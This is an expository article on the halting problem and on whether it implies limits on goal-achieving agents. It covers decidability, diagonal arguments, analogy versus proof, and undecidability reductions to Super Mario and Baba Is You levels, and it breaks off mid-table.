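# Arguments from the halting problem to limits on achieving goals in general

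## What the halting problem says, and what people infer from it about achieving goals

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every computer program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. Writers on artificial intelligence often infer from this theorem that no agent can achieve every goal.

Other versions of the argument conclude that nobody can check what an AI system will do, or that human-level AI is impossible. The theorem itself is not in dispute. Any flaw is in the inference, because the theorem is about answering a yes-or-no question and the conclusion is about achieving goals. Whether the conclusion follows depends on details that a loose statement of the theorem leaves out.

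### Programs and universal machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. As Norton explains in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, an algorithm must also give the right answer after finitely many steps and never give a wrong one.

The usual idealisation of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A head moves along an endless paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A finite table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. The machine stops when the table has no entry for its current state and symbol. Norton gives a two-line program that never stops. On a blank tape, the first line moves the head one cell to the right and the second moves it back, over and over. Logicians have since devised many other idealised computers, and these compute exactly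 the same functions as Turing machines. A result about Turing machines therefore applies to programs in any ordinary programming language, assuming the computer has as much memory as it needs.

A program's text is a string of symbols, so one program can take another as input. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program it receives as input. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) proves that such machines exist by describing an interpreter. The universal machine *U* receives the text of a machine *M* and an input *x*, keeps a record of *M*'s tape and state, and carries out *M*'s steps one at a time, so that *U*(*M*, *x*) = *M*(*x*). If *M* never stops on *x*, neither does *U*. *M* may have more states and a larger alphabet than *U*. Computer scientists call a system that can act as a universal machine "Turing-complete". In 2023, Liron Shapira adapted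 that word to coin "goal-complete", for an AI that takes any goal as input and acts effectively towards it.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. The question must have a blank that can be filled with different inputs. The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* gives the example of whether the number *x* is prime, which an algorithm must answer correctly for every *x*. According to lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College, decidability applies to a family of tasks that one algorithm handles uniformly, not to a single task with a single answer.

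Undecidability arises only when a single algorithm has to work for all programs. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is equivalent to the claim that this program runs for ever. The question of whether this one program stops is decidable in the technical sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right, even though nobody may know which.

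A question is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". Halting is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. If it hasn't stopped after a billion steps, we still can't answer "no", since it might stop at the next step.

Some of the "no" cases are easy too. A program that returns to exactly the same configuration, with the same tape, head position and state, will loop forever, and anyone can detect this by recording its configurations. The program that shuttles between two cells is an example. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the difficulty lies entirely with programs that neither stop nor repeat a configuration, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

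### The proof

Suppose that somebody has written a halting tester, `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program `p` and an input `x`, always finishes, and returns true if `p` stops on `x` and false if it does not. Anyone who had the tester could then write this short program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program `p`, uses the tester to predict whether `p` stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. A program can be run on its own text, just as a program that counts words can count the words in itself. So `contrary` can be run on `contrary`, and it must either stop or run forever.

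If `contrary` stops on its own text, it took the second branch, so `halts(contrary, contrary)` returned false. But false means that `contrary` does not stop on its own text, which is a contradiction.

If `contrary` runs for ever on its own text, it must have entered the loop, because the tester always finishes. So `halts(contrary, contrary)` returned true, which means that `contrary` stops on its own text, contradicting the assumption that it runs for ever.

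Each case leads to a contradiction. A beginner could program every part of `contrary` except the tester, so the tester cannot exist.

For any program *T* offered as a halting tester, the proof builds a program `contrary`, which Norton calls a nemesis. On that case, *T* either returns a wrong answer or never returns one. Its makers can patch *T* to get this case right, but the patched tester is a new program and has a new nemesis. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. It takes any proposed solver and builds a case on which that solver must fail, usually by making the case do the opposite of what the solver predicts. The name comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text, in which each entry records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The behaviour of `contrary` reverses every entry on the diagonal, so no row can match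 it. Some arguments about AI apply the same method to agents, with an environment as the nemesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives Emil Post's 1944 theorem that if one procedure confirms every "yes" to a question and another confirms every "no", the question is decidable, because one can alternate between the two procedures until one gives an answer. The halting problem has a procedure for "yes" but is undecidable, so no general method can eventually confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so.

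Most textbooks credit all this to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run for ever, producing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm decides whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu think this is close enough to the halting theorem to make a qualified credit fair. They find the self-referential argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

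### The exact scope of the theorem

The theorem is that no single algorithm, even with unlimited time and memory, can always finish and correctly determine whether any given program halts on any given input. If any part of this statement is dropped, the theorem no longer applies.

The words "all programs" matter most in practice. A tester that always answers "stops" is never wrong about programs that have no loops or recursion. Norton poses a puzzle about a vendor who promises that no program written in its programming language can hang. The promise can be true if the language is too weak to be Turing-complete. He also shows that every task with finitely many possible inputs and outputs has a program that performs it, because the program can contain a table of the right answers.

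The theorem also does not apply to a tester that may sometimes return "don't know". It rules out a tester that answers correctly for every program, but it does not determine how good an imperfect tester can be, or how many of the programs that people actually write it would fail on.

The theorem sets no limit on the tester's time or memory, so faster hardware would not get around it. But it sets no limit on the tested programs' time or memory either. Real computers, as Norton remarks, are weaker than Turing machines because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with fixed memory and no outside input has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. Keeping a record of its configurations would therefore show, in principle, whether it halts. There are usually too many configurations for this to help, but the obstacle is then the time and memory required,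 which the halting theorem does not address.

### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Proofs that other problems are undecidable usually use a reduction rather than repeating the diagonal argument. A reduction is a computable translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. In the notation of Bruda (2020), a reduction from *L*₁ to *L*₂ is a computable function *τ* such that *w* is in *L*₁ exactly when *τ*(*w*) is in *L*₂. If an algorithm decided *L*₂, one could decide *L*₁ by translating each instance with *τ* and running that algorithm on the result. So if *L*₁ is undecidable, *L*₂ is too.

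Hamkins and Nenu describe a small example, the problem of telling whether a program ever prints a particular symbol. We can rewrite any program so that it behaves as before, except that just before stopping it prints a special symbol that it never otherwise uses. On any input, the new program prints the symbol if and only if the old one stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every program and input, whether the program ever prints that symbol would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

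To show that a problem is at least as hard as the halting problem, one has to translate halting questions into that problem. A translation in the other direction doesn't show this. For example, one can turn the question whether *n* is prime into a halting question by writing a program that tests *n*, stops if it is prime and loops forever if it is not. This is a valid reduction from primality to halting, but primality is still decidable. Similarly, observing that a task "involves" halting, or that a halting tester would help with it, doesn't show that the task is as hard as the halting problem.

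Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether the function a program computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, suppose an algorithm could recognise the programs that compute squares. Given a program *a* and an input *i*, one can write a new program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns *n*². If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* computes squares, and if *a* does not stop, *t* never returns anything. Applying the algorithm to *t* would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*. The same argument works for any property that some program has and that a program which never returns anything lacks. If a program which never returns anything has the property, the argument can be applied to the property's opposite.

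Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, that is, which output (if any) goes with each input, and not the program's text or running time. We can decide whether a program is longer than a hundred lines by counting them, and whether it stops within a thousand steps on the input 7 by running it for a thousand steps. Two programs that sort lists equally correctly are the same for the theorem's purposes, even if one takes a second and the other a year. Some questions outside the theorem are still undecidable. Whether a program ever executes its line 26 depends on how the text is laid out, so the theorem does not cover it, but the Waterloo page lists it among the questions equivalent to halting.

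### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment receives those actions and returns observations, along with rewards if any are defined. A goal is either a set of outcomes to bring about, such as winning at chess, or a score over outcomes to make high, such as delivering parcels over the shortest distance. A goal is reachable in an environment if some course of action would bring it about there, whether or not anyone knows which.

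These definitions do not require the agent to be a program. The halting theorem is about algorithms, so an argument that uses it to show limits on agents must also assume that those agents are algorithms. That assumption is safe for software, but it is a substantial claim about human beings.

Read literally, "no agent can achieve every goal" hardly needs a theorem. No agent can make a coin land heads and tails on the same toss. What people infer from the halting problem is something more interesting than this, but it is not always the same thing, and at least four conclusions go under similar words:

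1. No algorithm can tell, for every goal and environment, whether the goal is reachable.
2. No algorithm can reach every reachable goal.
3. No single agent does well in every environment.
4. No algorithm can tell, for every program, what goals that program will pursue.

Each of them needs its own argument.

Conclusion 1 is about a yes-or-no question, so the halting theorem can apply to it directly, given a reduction. The reduction must turn any program and input into an environment and a goal that is reachable exactly when the program halts. Whether such a reduction exists depends on which environments are allowed. None exists for finite mazes, because an algorithm can mark every reachable square and check whether the exit is among them.

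Conclusion 2 concerns performance only on goals that can be achieved. The halting theorem does provide one family of examples. Suppose the environment presents a program and an input, and the goal is to reply correctly whether the program halts on that input. One of the two replies is right, so each such goal is achievable, but no algorithm achieves them all. This argument is sound, but it leaves open what happens with goals that don't consist of answering undecidable questions, which are most of the goals people have in mind when they worry about capable machines.

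Conclusion 3 can be true for reasons unrelated to computation. For example, two environments might look identical at the start and each let the agent press one of two buttons, once. The left button gives a reward in the first environment, and the right button does in the second. No agent that always presses the same button does well in both, and an agent that tosses a coin can expect to win only half the time in each. Unlimited computing power would not help. A diagonal argument can also support conclusion 3, but it shows that each agent of a certain kind fails in some environment, which may be different for each agent.

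Conclusion 4 is about somebody inspecting the agent rather than the agent itself. Rice's theorem applies here only if "pursuing a goal" is defined as a property of the function a program computes. Even then, the result would concern a checker that must handle all programs. It also wouldn't depend on how capable those programs are. Any such checker might be unable to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal, even if the agent achieves every goal it can or never achieves any.

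## How to tell an analogy from a proof

A writer can use the halting theorem to prove a limit on agents, or can note that achieving goals resembles testing programs for halting and expect a similar limit. The two arguments are often worded the same way. Philosophers and mathematicians have studied when to trust an argument from resemblance, and their criteria also show what would make it a proof.

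### How arguments from analogy work

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between a familiar subject, the source, and a less familiar one, the target. The source has a further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target has the same feature or a similar one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, such premises can support the conclusion but do not guarantee it.

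The philosopher Mary Hesse set out these arguments in a table with a column for each subject. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her simplest example, in which somebody wonders whether there are people on the Moon:

| Earth | Moon | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative |
| humans | ? | neutral |

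The positive analogy consists of the features we know both subjects share, and the negative analogy consists of those we know they don't. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have, and the conclusion always comes from this part. Hesse also distinguished the horizontal relations between the columns from the vertical relations within one column. The deciding relation in this example is the vertical one between humans and air. Humans need air, so the missing atmosphere counts heavily against people on the Moon, however many other rows match.

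According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. It says that counting the similarities and subtracting the differences fails because many similarities are irrelevant, and gives an example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

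Hesse therefore required that the similarities be observable, that the vertical relations be causal, and that no essential difference be known. Her requirements suit the natural sciences better than mathematics, which has no causal relations. Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) proposes a more general theory with two conditions. The first is a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature. In mathematics this connection is a proof. The second is a potential for generalisation, which means that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known critical difference to prevent it. A difference is critical if it removes something the connection in the source depends on.

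For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Bartha would start from a proof of the fact about rectangles. One short proof uses the inequality √(*xy*) ≤ (*x* + *y*)/2, which holds for positive numbers and becomes an equality only when *x* = *y*. If *x* and *y* are the rectangle's side lengths, the perimeter fixes (*x* + *y*)/2, so the area *xy* is largest when *x* = *y*.

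The proof extends to three positive numbers. The cube root of their product is never greater than their average. We can apply this to the areas of the box's three kinds of face, *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. Their product is the square of the volume *V*, and their average is a sixth of the surface area *S*, so *V*^(2/3) ≤ *S*/6. Equality holds only when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. This proves the result for boxes without relying on the comparison with rectangles.

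Critics think that Bartha's conditions accept too many analogies. Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, write the area of a rectangle with an extra term, sin^(2−2)(*xy*), in which the first 2 is the number of dimensions and the second is a constant. In two dimensions the term equals 1 and does not affect which rectangle is best. In three dimensions the exponent becomes 1 and the term becomes an actual sine, so there is no reason to expect the cube to be best. They argue that Bartha's account gives this contrived analogy as much support as the sensible one. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, prefer to keep a version of Hesse's first requirement, that a similarity counts only if we could recognise its significance without the argument that relies on it.

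Similar wording, like similar formulas, does not show that a proof about programs also applies to agents. "No algorithm handles every program" and "no agent achieves every goal" have the same grammar, but a writer can give almost any claim that grammar.

### Euler's sum, where the analogy led to a truth

In 1650 Pietro Mengoli asked for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/*n*² over all positive whole numbers. Mengoli, Leibniz and Jakob Bernoulli all failed to find it, according to *Plus* magazine. Leonhard Euler succeeded in 1735 by treating the sine function as if it were a polynomial, which is a finite sum of powers of *x*, such as 1 − 3*x* + 2*x*². George Pólya made Euler's argument one of the main examples in his 1954 study of mathematical guessing. He writes in the preface, reprinted in Cut the Knot's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, that mathematicians have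 to guess a theorem before they prove it.

Euler began with a fact about polynomials. Suppose that a polynomial of degree *n* (its highest power is *x*ⁿ) equals 1 at *x* = 0 and has *n* different zeros, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Then it equals the product

(1 − *x*/*a*₁)(1 − *x*/*a*₂) … (1 − *x*/*a*ₙ).

The lecture note *Euler's proof* explains why the polynomial equals the product. They have the same zeros and the same degree, so one is a constant multiple of the other. Both equal 1 at *x* = 0, so the constant is 1.

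The function sin *x*/*x* has a series that looks like a polynomial but never ends:

sin *x*/*x* = 1 − *x*²/6 + *x*⁴/120 − …

It equals 1 at *x* = 0, and its zeros are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler wrote it as a product of the same form, which becomes, when we pair each zero with its negative,

sin *x*/*x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²) …

If we multiply this out, the coefficient of *x*² is −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …). In the series it is −1/6. Setting the two equal and multiplying by −π² gives

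1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

Euler's answer is correct, but his argument does not prove it. The proof for polynomials compares degrees, but sin *x*/*x* has no degree. For example, the function e^(*x*²) · sin *x*/*x* has the same zeros and also equals 1 at *x* = 0, but its coefficient of *x*² is 5/6, so Euler's steps would give −5π²/6 for a sum of positive numbers. About a century later, Karl Weierstrass proved that such functions can be written as products with an extra exponential factor, and one can show that this factor is 1 for sin *x*/*x*.

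In Pólya's account, Euler knew that the step was daring but had other reasons to trust the answer. He had already computed the sum to several decimal places, and it agreed with π²/6 (about 1.644934). The same method also gave the right value for a series whose sum Leibniz had found. Euler kept looking and published a better proof about ten years later. Cangiotti and Nappo think instead that he believed the original argument was a proof. Whatever Euler believed, the analogy was not a proof, though the numerical agreement was strong evidence for the answer. Pólya did not object to heuristic reasoning itself. In a passage quoted in *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning*, he objects to confusing it with rigorous proof, and even more to passing it off as one.

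Bartha's conditions do not clearly settle this case. The proof above explicitly assumes a finite degree, which sin *x*/*x* does not have, and this looks like a critical difference. But Cangiotti and Nappo report that Euler's argument counts as plausible on Bartha's account. They also object more generally that, on this account, the strength of an analogy depends on which proof one picks in the source domain, and they illustrate this with the medians of triangles and tetrahedra.

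People also disagree about how much support an analogy can give. Bartha thinks that in mathematics it can make a conjecture worth investigating. Nappo and colleagues think it can also raise confidence in a conjecture that mathematicians already find plausible. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1973 Pierre Deligne proved a close counterpart of it in algebraic geometry. Several experts count his theorem among the best reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody counts it as a proof.

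### Factorisation, where a detail broke the analogy

Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. For example, 60 is 2 · 2 · 3 · 5 and has no other prime factorisation. It is natural to expect the same of the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers and √−5 is a number whose square is −5. We can add, subtract and multiply these numbers without leaving the collection, as with ordinary integers. The analogy even works in a neighbouring case, because the numbers *a* + *b*√−1 do have unique factorisation. But with √−5 it fails:

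6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

To confirm that this is a real failure, we check that none of the four factors breaks up further. The norm of *a* + *b*√−5 is defined as *a*² + 5*b*². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and only 1 and −1 have norm 1. The norms of 2, 3, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 are 4, 9, 6 and 6. If one of these numbers were a product of two others, neither of them 1 or −1, then one of its factors would have norm 2 or 3. But *a*² + 5*b*² is at least 5 when *b* is not zero, and is a perfect square when *b* is zero, so it is never 2 or 3. The two factorisations of 6 are therefore complete and different.

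The proof that ordinary integers factor uniquely into primes shows what went wrong. It relies on division with remainder, which lets us divide any integer by any nonzero integer and leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. This implies that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, and uniqueness follows.

With the norm as the measure of size, dividing 1 + √−5 by 2 would have to leave a remainder of norm below 4. But subtracting a multiple of 2 always leaves a number *a* + *b*√−5 with *a* and *b* odd, so its norm is at least 1 + 5 = 6. Division with remainder therefore fails. The step that depends on it also fails, because 2 divides the product (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) but neither factor. With √−1 in place of √−5, the division works, because dividing 1 + √−1 by 2 leaves a remainder of norm 2, which is below 4.

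Experts can easily mistake an analogy for a proof too. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed unique factorisation, which holds for the whole numbers, also holds in certain related number systems. Ernst Kummer had already shown that it fails in some of them. Listing more similarities between these systems and the whole numbers would not have helped Lamé, because one particular step of his proof was wrong.

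### When a reduction provides the link

A reduction is the strongest connection an argument can have to the halting theorem. It translates every halting question into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. This proves that the new problem is also undecidable, even if the two problems look nothing alike.

In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott describes a reduction from the halting problem to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. People have built patterns of cells that carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Abbott concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the grid eventually settles into a configuration that stays the same or repeats.

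To reduce the halting problem to the question of whether a Game of Life pattern settles, we must translate each program into a pattern that settles exactly when the program stops. A program that moves back and forth between two cells of its tape forever never stops, but a pattern that imitates it would repeat, which counts as settling. We can fix this by first rewriting every program to count its steps on a spare part of the tape, so that a program that runs forever never returns to the same configuration. We must also ensure that the pattern settles whenever the program stops. The Game of Life can run any program without these precautions, but the reduction is incomplete without them.

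### When the same proof works in both places

An argument can also reuse the method of the halting proof without translating any halting questions, but its author then has to prove every step again for the new subject. Bartha gives an example from Pólya in which this works. A flat shape is projected perpendicularly onto another plane, tilted at an angle α. A rectangle of area *A* with one side parallel to the line where the planes meet has a projection of area *A* cos α. Halving such rectangles gives the result for right-angled triangles, combining these gives all triangles, and combining triangles gives all polygons. Bartha contrasts this with a theorem of calculus about inverting functions. The version for one variable suggests the version for several variables, but its easy proof does not carry over, and the general case needs new ideas.

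Diagonal arguments carry over from one problem to another under specific conditions. In 1969, F. William Lawvere showed that several famous ones are instances of a single theorem, which he stated in category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures. Noson Yanofsky's 2003 paper *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restated the theorem with ordinary sets and functions.

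Take a table in which the same collection of things labels both the rows and the columns, and write *f*(*s*, *t*) for the entry in row *s* and column *t*. Let α be a function that changes every possible entry into a different one. In other words, α has no fixed point, which would be an entry *y* with α(*y*) = *y*. Now go down the diagonal and change each entry:

*g*(*t*) = α(*f*(*t*, *t*)).

The theorem is that no row of the table is the same as *g*. Suppose row *s* were the same as *g*. Then *f*(*s*, *t*) = *g*(*t*) for every *t*, including *t* = *s*. So *f*(*s*, *s*) = *g*(*s*) = α(*f*(*s*, *s*)), which means that α leaves this entry unchanged. But α changes every entry, so there is no such row.

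Georg Cantor's theorem that no list contains every set of whole numbers is one instance. Number the sets on the list, and let the entry in row *s* and column *t* record whether the number *t* belongs to set *s*. If α swaps "yes" and "no", then *g* describes a set that is missing from the list. In the halting proof, the rows are programs, the columns are their texts, and *g* describes the behaviour of `contrary`. Lawvere also covered Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The contrapositive of the result is a fixed-point theorem: if every possible *g* has a row, then every α has a fixed point.

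An argument that claims to follow this pattern has to meet three conditions:

1. **Something must change every entry.** Swapping does this when the only entries are "yes" and "no". But suppose that the entries are numbers from 0 to 1 and only continuous changes are allowed. Every such change leaves some number where it was, as replacing *y* by 1 − *y* leaves ½. Yanofsky warns that his simpler version can hide this problem, because functions that have to preserve some structure are scarcer than functions in general.
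2. **Each row must have a column of its own in which *g* differs from it.** The diagonal is the simplest way to arrange this. Yanofsky proves a more general version in which the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one.
3. **The function *g* must be one that the rows were supposed to include.** The theorem shows only that *g* has no row, and this is a contradiction only if somebody claimed that it had one. In the halting proof, anyone with a tester could write `contrary`, so `contrary` is a program and must have a row. Without the tester, the missing row is no contradiction.

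To prove that a halting-problem argument limits agents, the arguer must show that for each agent there is an environment whose response defeats whatever that agent does. The arguer must also show that the agent was supposed to succeed in these environments.

Yanofsky sums up his examples by saying that there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties. Taken literally, this is too broad, because he also uses a related theorem to show that some program prints its own description.

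### When there is only a resemblance

A resemblance to the halting problem can suggest that a reduction or a diagonal argument might exist. Until someone finds one, the halting theorem doesn't prove the conclusion.

The logician Torkel Franzén collected arguments of this kind about Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is closely related to the halting theorem, in his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which have a precise language, axioms and mechanical rules of proof. If such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, there is some statement of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. One of Franzén's examples is the argument that the Bible cannot contain all the answers, because Gödel showed that no consistent system is complete. He replies that the Bible is not a formal system. It has no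 axioms or mechanical rules of proof, so the theorem cannot show that it leaves questions unanswered.

Gödel's theorem does not show that a final theory of physics is impossible. Such a theory might well be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and it would then leave some statement of arithmetic undecided. But this would not show that its description of the physical world was incomplete. Arguments about agents can make the same mistake. No program can answer every halting question correctly, but it does not follow that there is a parcel no program can deliver.

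### Checking an argument part by part

The first step in checking an argument of this kind is to write out its full conclusion, including words such as "every" and "no". The next is to list the parts of the halting theorem and its proof, write the claimed counterpart beside each, and mark any counterpart that is missing or different. The table below does this for the claim that no agent can achieve every reachable goal, because no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

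| Part of the theorem or proof | Claimed counterpart | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cases: every program with every input | Every reachable goal in every environment | Unclear until the arguer says which environments count |
| Task: say whether the program stops | Bring about an outcome | Different |
| Solver: one algorithm | One agent | Present if the agent is software |
| Standard: always finishes and is always right | Always achieves the goal | Unclear about deadlines and failed attempts |
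| Resources: no limit on the solver's time or memory | None given | Missing |
| Self-application: a program can receive its own text | An environment built from the agent's own program | Missing |
| Reversal: `contrary` does the opposite of what the tester predicts | An environment that defeats whatever the agent does, though the goal is reachable | Missing |

How serious a mark is depends on whether the proof relies on the part in question, as with Bartha's critical differences. The missing entry for the solver's resources does little harm, because a task that is impossible with unlimited time and memory is also impossible with less. The difference in the task is much more serious. The halting proof needs the tester to give an answer, since `contrary`'s behavior depends on that answer, but an agent can achieve a goal without answering any question about it.

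An arguer can fill the gaps with a reduction or a diagonal argument. A reduction can leave the last two rows empty, because the halting theorem already supplies that part of the proof, but the arguer must show that the translation is computable and that the answers always agree. A diagonal argument needs no translation, but the arguer must fill in the last two rows, and the environment in the last row must be one that the conclusion covers. If the arguer gives neither, the argument is an analogy. Its conclusion may still be true, as Euler's was, but it needs another proof.

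## Testing for a reduction: goals that can be reached only if a program halts

For some families of goals, a reduction from the halting problem proves that no algorithm can tell in every case whether the goal is reachable. Video games are the clearest examples because each level has a definite goal and fixed rules.

### A Super Mario level that runs a program

Demaine, Hall and colleagues (2024) proved in *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* that, for several Super Mario Bros. games, no algorithm can decide for every level whether a player can steer the character Mario past gaps and enemies to the end. The proof required lifting some of the games' built-in limits. Their method extends one that Linus Hamilton used in 2014 for another game, *Braid*.

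They translate counter machines rather than Turing machines. A counter machine has a few counters, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions of four kinds:

- Inc(*c*): add 1 to counter *c* and go to the next instruction.
- Dec(*c*): subtract 1 from counter *c*, or leave it alone if it is 0, and go to the next instruction.
- JZ(*c*, *i*): if counter *c* is 0, jump to instruction *i*. Otherwise go to the next instruction.
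- Halt: stop.

Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that no algorithm decides whether such a machine ever reaches Halt, even if it has only two counters. Here is a small machine with counters A and B:

```
1: JZ(A, 4)
2: Dec(A)
3: JZ(B, 1)
4: Halt
```

No instruction changes B, so if B starts at 0, instruction 3 always jumps back to instruction 1. The machine therefore counts A down to 0 and halts. If we replace Dec(A) with Inc(A) and start A at 2, A grows forever and the machine never halts.

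In the level, each counter becomes a place where small walking enemies called Goombas collect, and the number of Goombas there is the counter's value. In the version for *Super Mario Maker*, the Goombas stand on a platform, and three paths run past it:

- **Adding.** Mario has to land on a switch that briefly turns coins into solid bricks. The bricks trap exactly one Goomba. When they turn back into coins, the Goomba drops onto the platform.
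- **Subtracting.** Mario hits a block from below, which bounces one Goomba off the platform and towards a row of spikes. The row is too long for a single jump, so Mario has to bounce off the Goomba to get across. If the platform was empty, he cannot cross.
- **Testing for zero.** The path leads up through the platform from below. If any Goombas are on the platform, one of them is in the way and Mario dies. If the platform is empty, he passes.

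A JZ instruction needs a fork with one exit for "zero" and another for "not zero". The subtracting path and the zero-testing path form this fork when their entrances are joined, because Mario can get through only one of them at any time. Further paths put back the Goomba that the test removed.

The table follows the machine and Mario when A starts at 2 and B at 0.

| Step | Instruction | A afterwards | What Mario does |
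|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JZ(A, 4) | 2 | Takes the "not zero" exit to instruction 2 |
| 2 | Dec(A) | 1 | Removes one Goomba |
| 3 | JZ(B, 1) | 1 | Takes the "zero" exit back to instruction 1 |
| 4 | JZ(A, 4) | 1 | Takes the "not zero" exit to instruction 2 |
| 5 | Dec(A) | 0 | Removes the last Goomba |
| 6 | JZ(B, 1) | 0 | Takes the "zero" exit back to instruction 1 |
| 7 | JZ(A, 4) | 0 | Takes the "zero" exit to instruction 4 |
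| 8 | Halt | 0 | Reaches the goal |

Several instructions may use the same counter, so Mario needs a way back to the instruction he came from. The proof gives each instruction its own small counter as a bookmark. Mario adds 1 to the bookmark before he goes to the main counter. When he comes out, he can head for any instruction, but each return path makes him subtract 1 from that instruction's bookmark, and he gets stuck if the bookmark is at 0. Only the bookmark of the instruction he came from is above 0, so he can get through only on that instruction's return path, which leads to the next instruction. A JZ instruction has two return paths, one for each result of the test.

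Finally, the level's goal takes the place of Halt. If the machine halts, a player who follows the paths reaches the goal. If the machine runs for ever, the player can go round for ever, get stuck or die, but cannot reach the goal. An algorithm that could decide whether any given level is winnable would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof has to deal with the player's freedom as well as with the machine. A counter machine never has a choice, but a player can do something different at every moment, and a single shortcut to the goal would ruin the translation. In the *New Super Mario Bros.* games, for example, Demaine and colleagues could not force exactly one Goomba through a gate. Sometimes two get through. They solved this by keeping two groups of Goombas, which we can call the low group and the high group, for each number *n*:

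- To add 1 to *n*, Mario adds to the low group twice and to the high group four times. Each addition brings one or two Goombas, so the low group gains at most four and the high group at least four.
- To subtract 1 from *n*, he subtracts from the low group four times and from the high group twice. The low group loses at least four and the high group at most four.

The low group therefore never has more than 4*n* Goombas, and the high group never has fewer than 4*n*. If *n* is 0, the low group is empty, so Mario cannot subtract. If *n* is at least 1, the high group is not empty, so he cannot pass the test for zero. A careful player can keep both groups at exactly 4*n*, so every legal move remains possible.

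Demaine and colleagues also show that recognising a winnable level is no harder than recognising a program that halts. An algorithm can simulate each sequence of button presses in turn and will find a win if there is one, so whether a level can be won is semi-decidable, as halting is.

### What the game must have room for

The theorem is about generalised games, in which any number of Goombas can exist and gather in one place, and the level's timer is either exponentially long or absent. The actual *New Super Mario Bros. Wii* has a timer, and its pipes stop releasing Goombas when eight are on the screen.

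The levels can be small. In 1996 Ivan Korec designed a universal counter machine with 32 instructions, and Demaine and colleagues built it on a single screen of *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*. The screen's layout is fixed, and the starting numbers of Goombas encode the program that the machine runs. If the game's limits are lifted, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers make the screen winnable.

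Geller (2022) studies *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules during play by pushing the blocks of words that spell them out. The game as sold is decidable because it has finitely many kinds of object and never keeps more than six copies of one object on the same tile. A level of a given size therefore has finitely many arrangements, and an algorithm can search them all for a win. Geller then adds to one side of the level an infinitely long corridor, two tiles high, in which objects keep their positions. With this one change, no algorithm can decide which levels are winnable.

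His reduction starts from Post's correspondence problem, which logicians already knew to be undecidable. An instance is a set of tiles with one string of digits on the top and another on the bottom. The question is whether one can lay tiles in a row, using each as often as one likes, so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. Geller's example has five tiles:

| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
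|---|---|---|---|---|---|
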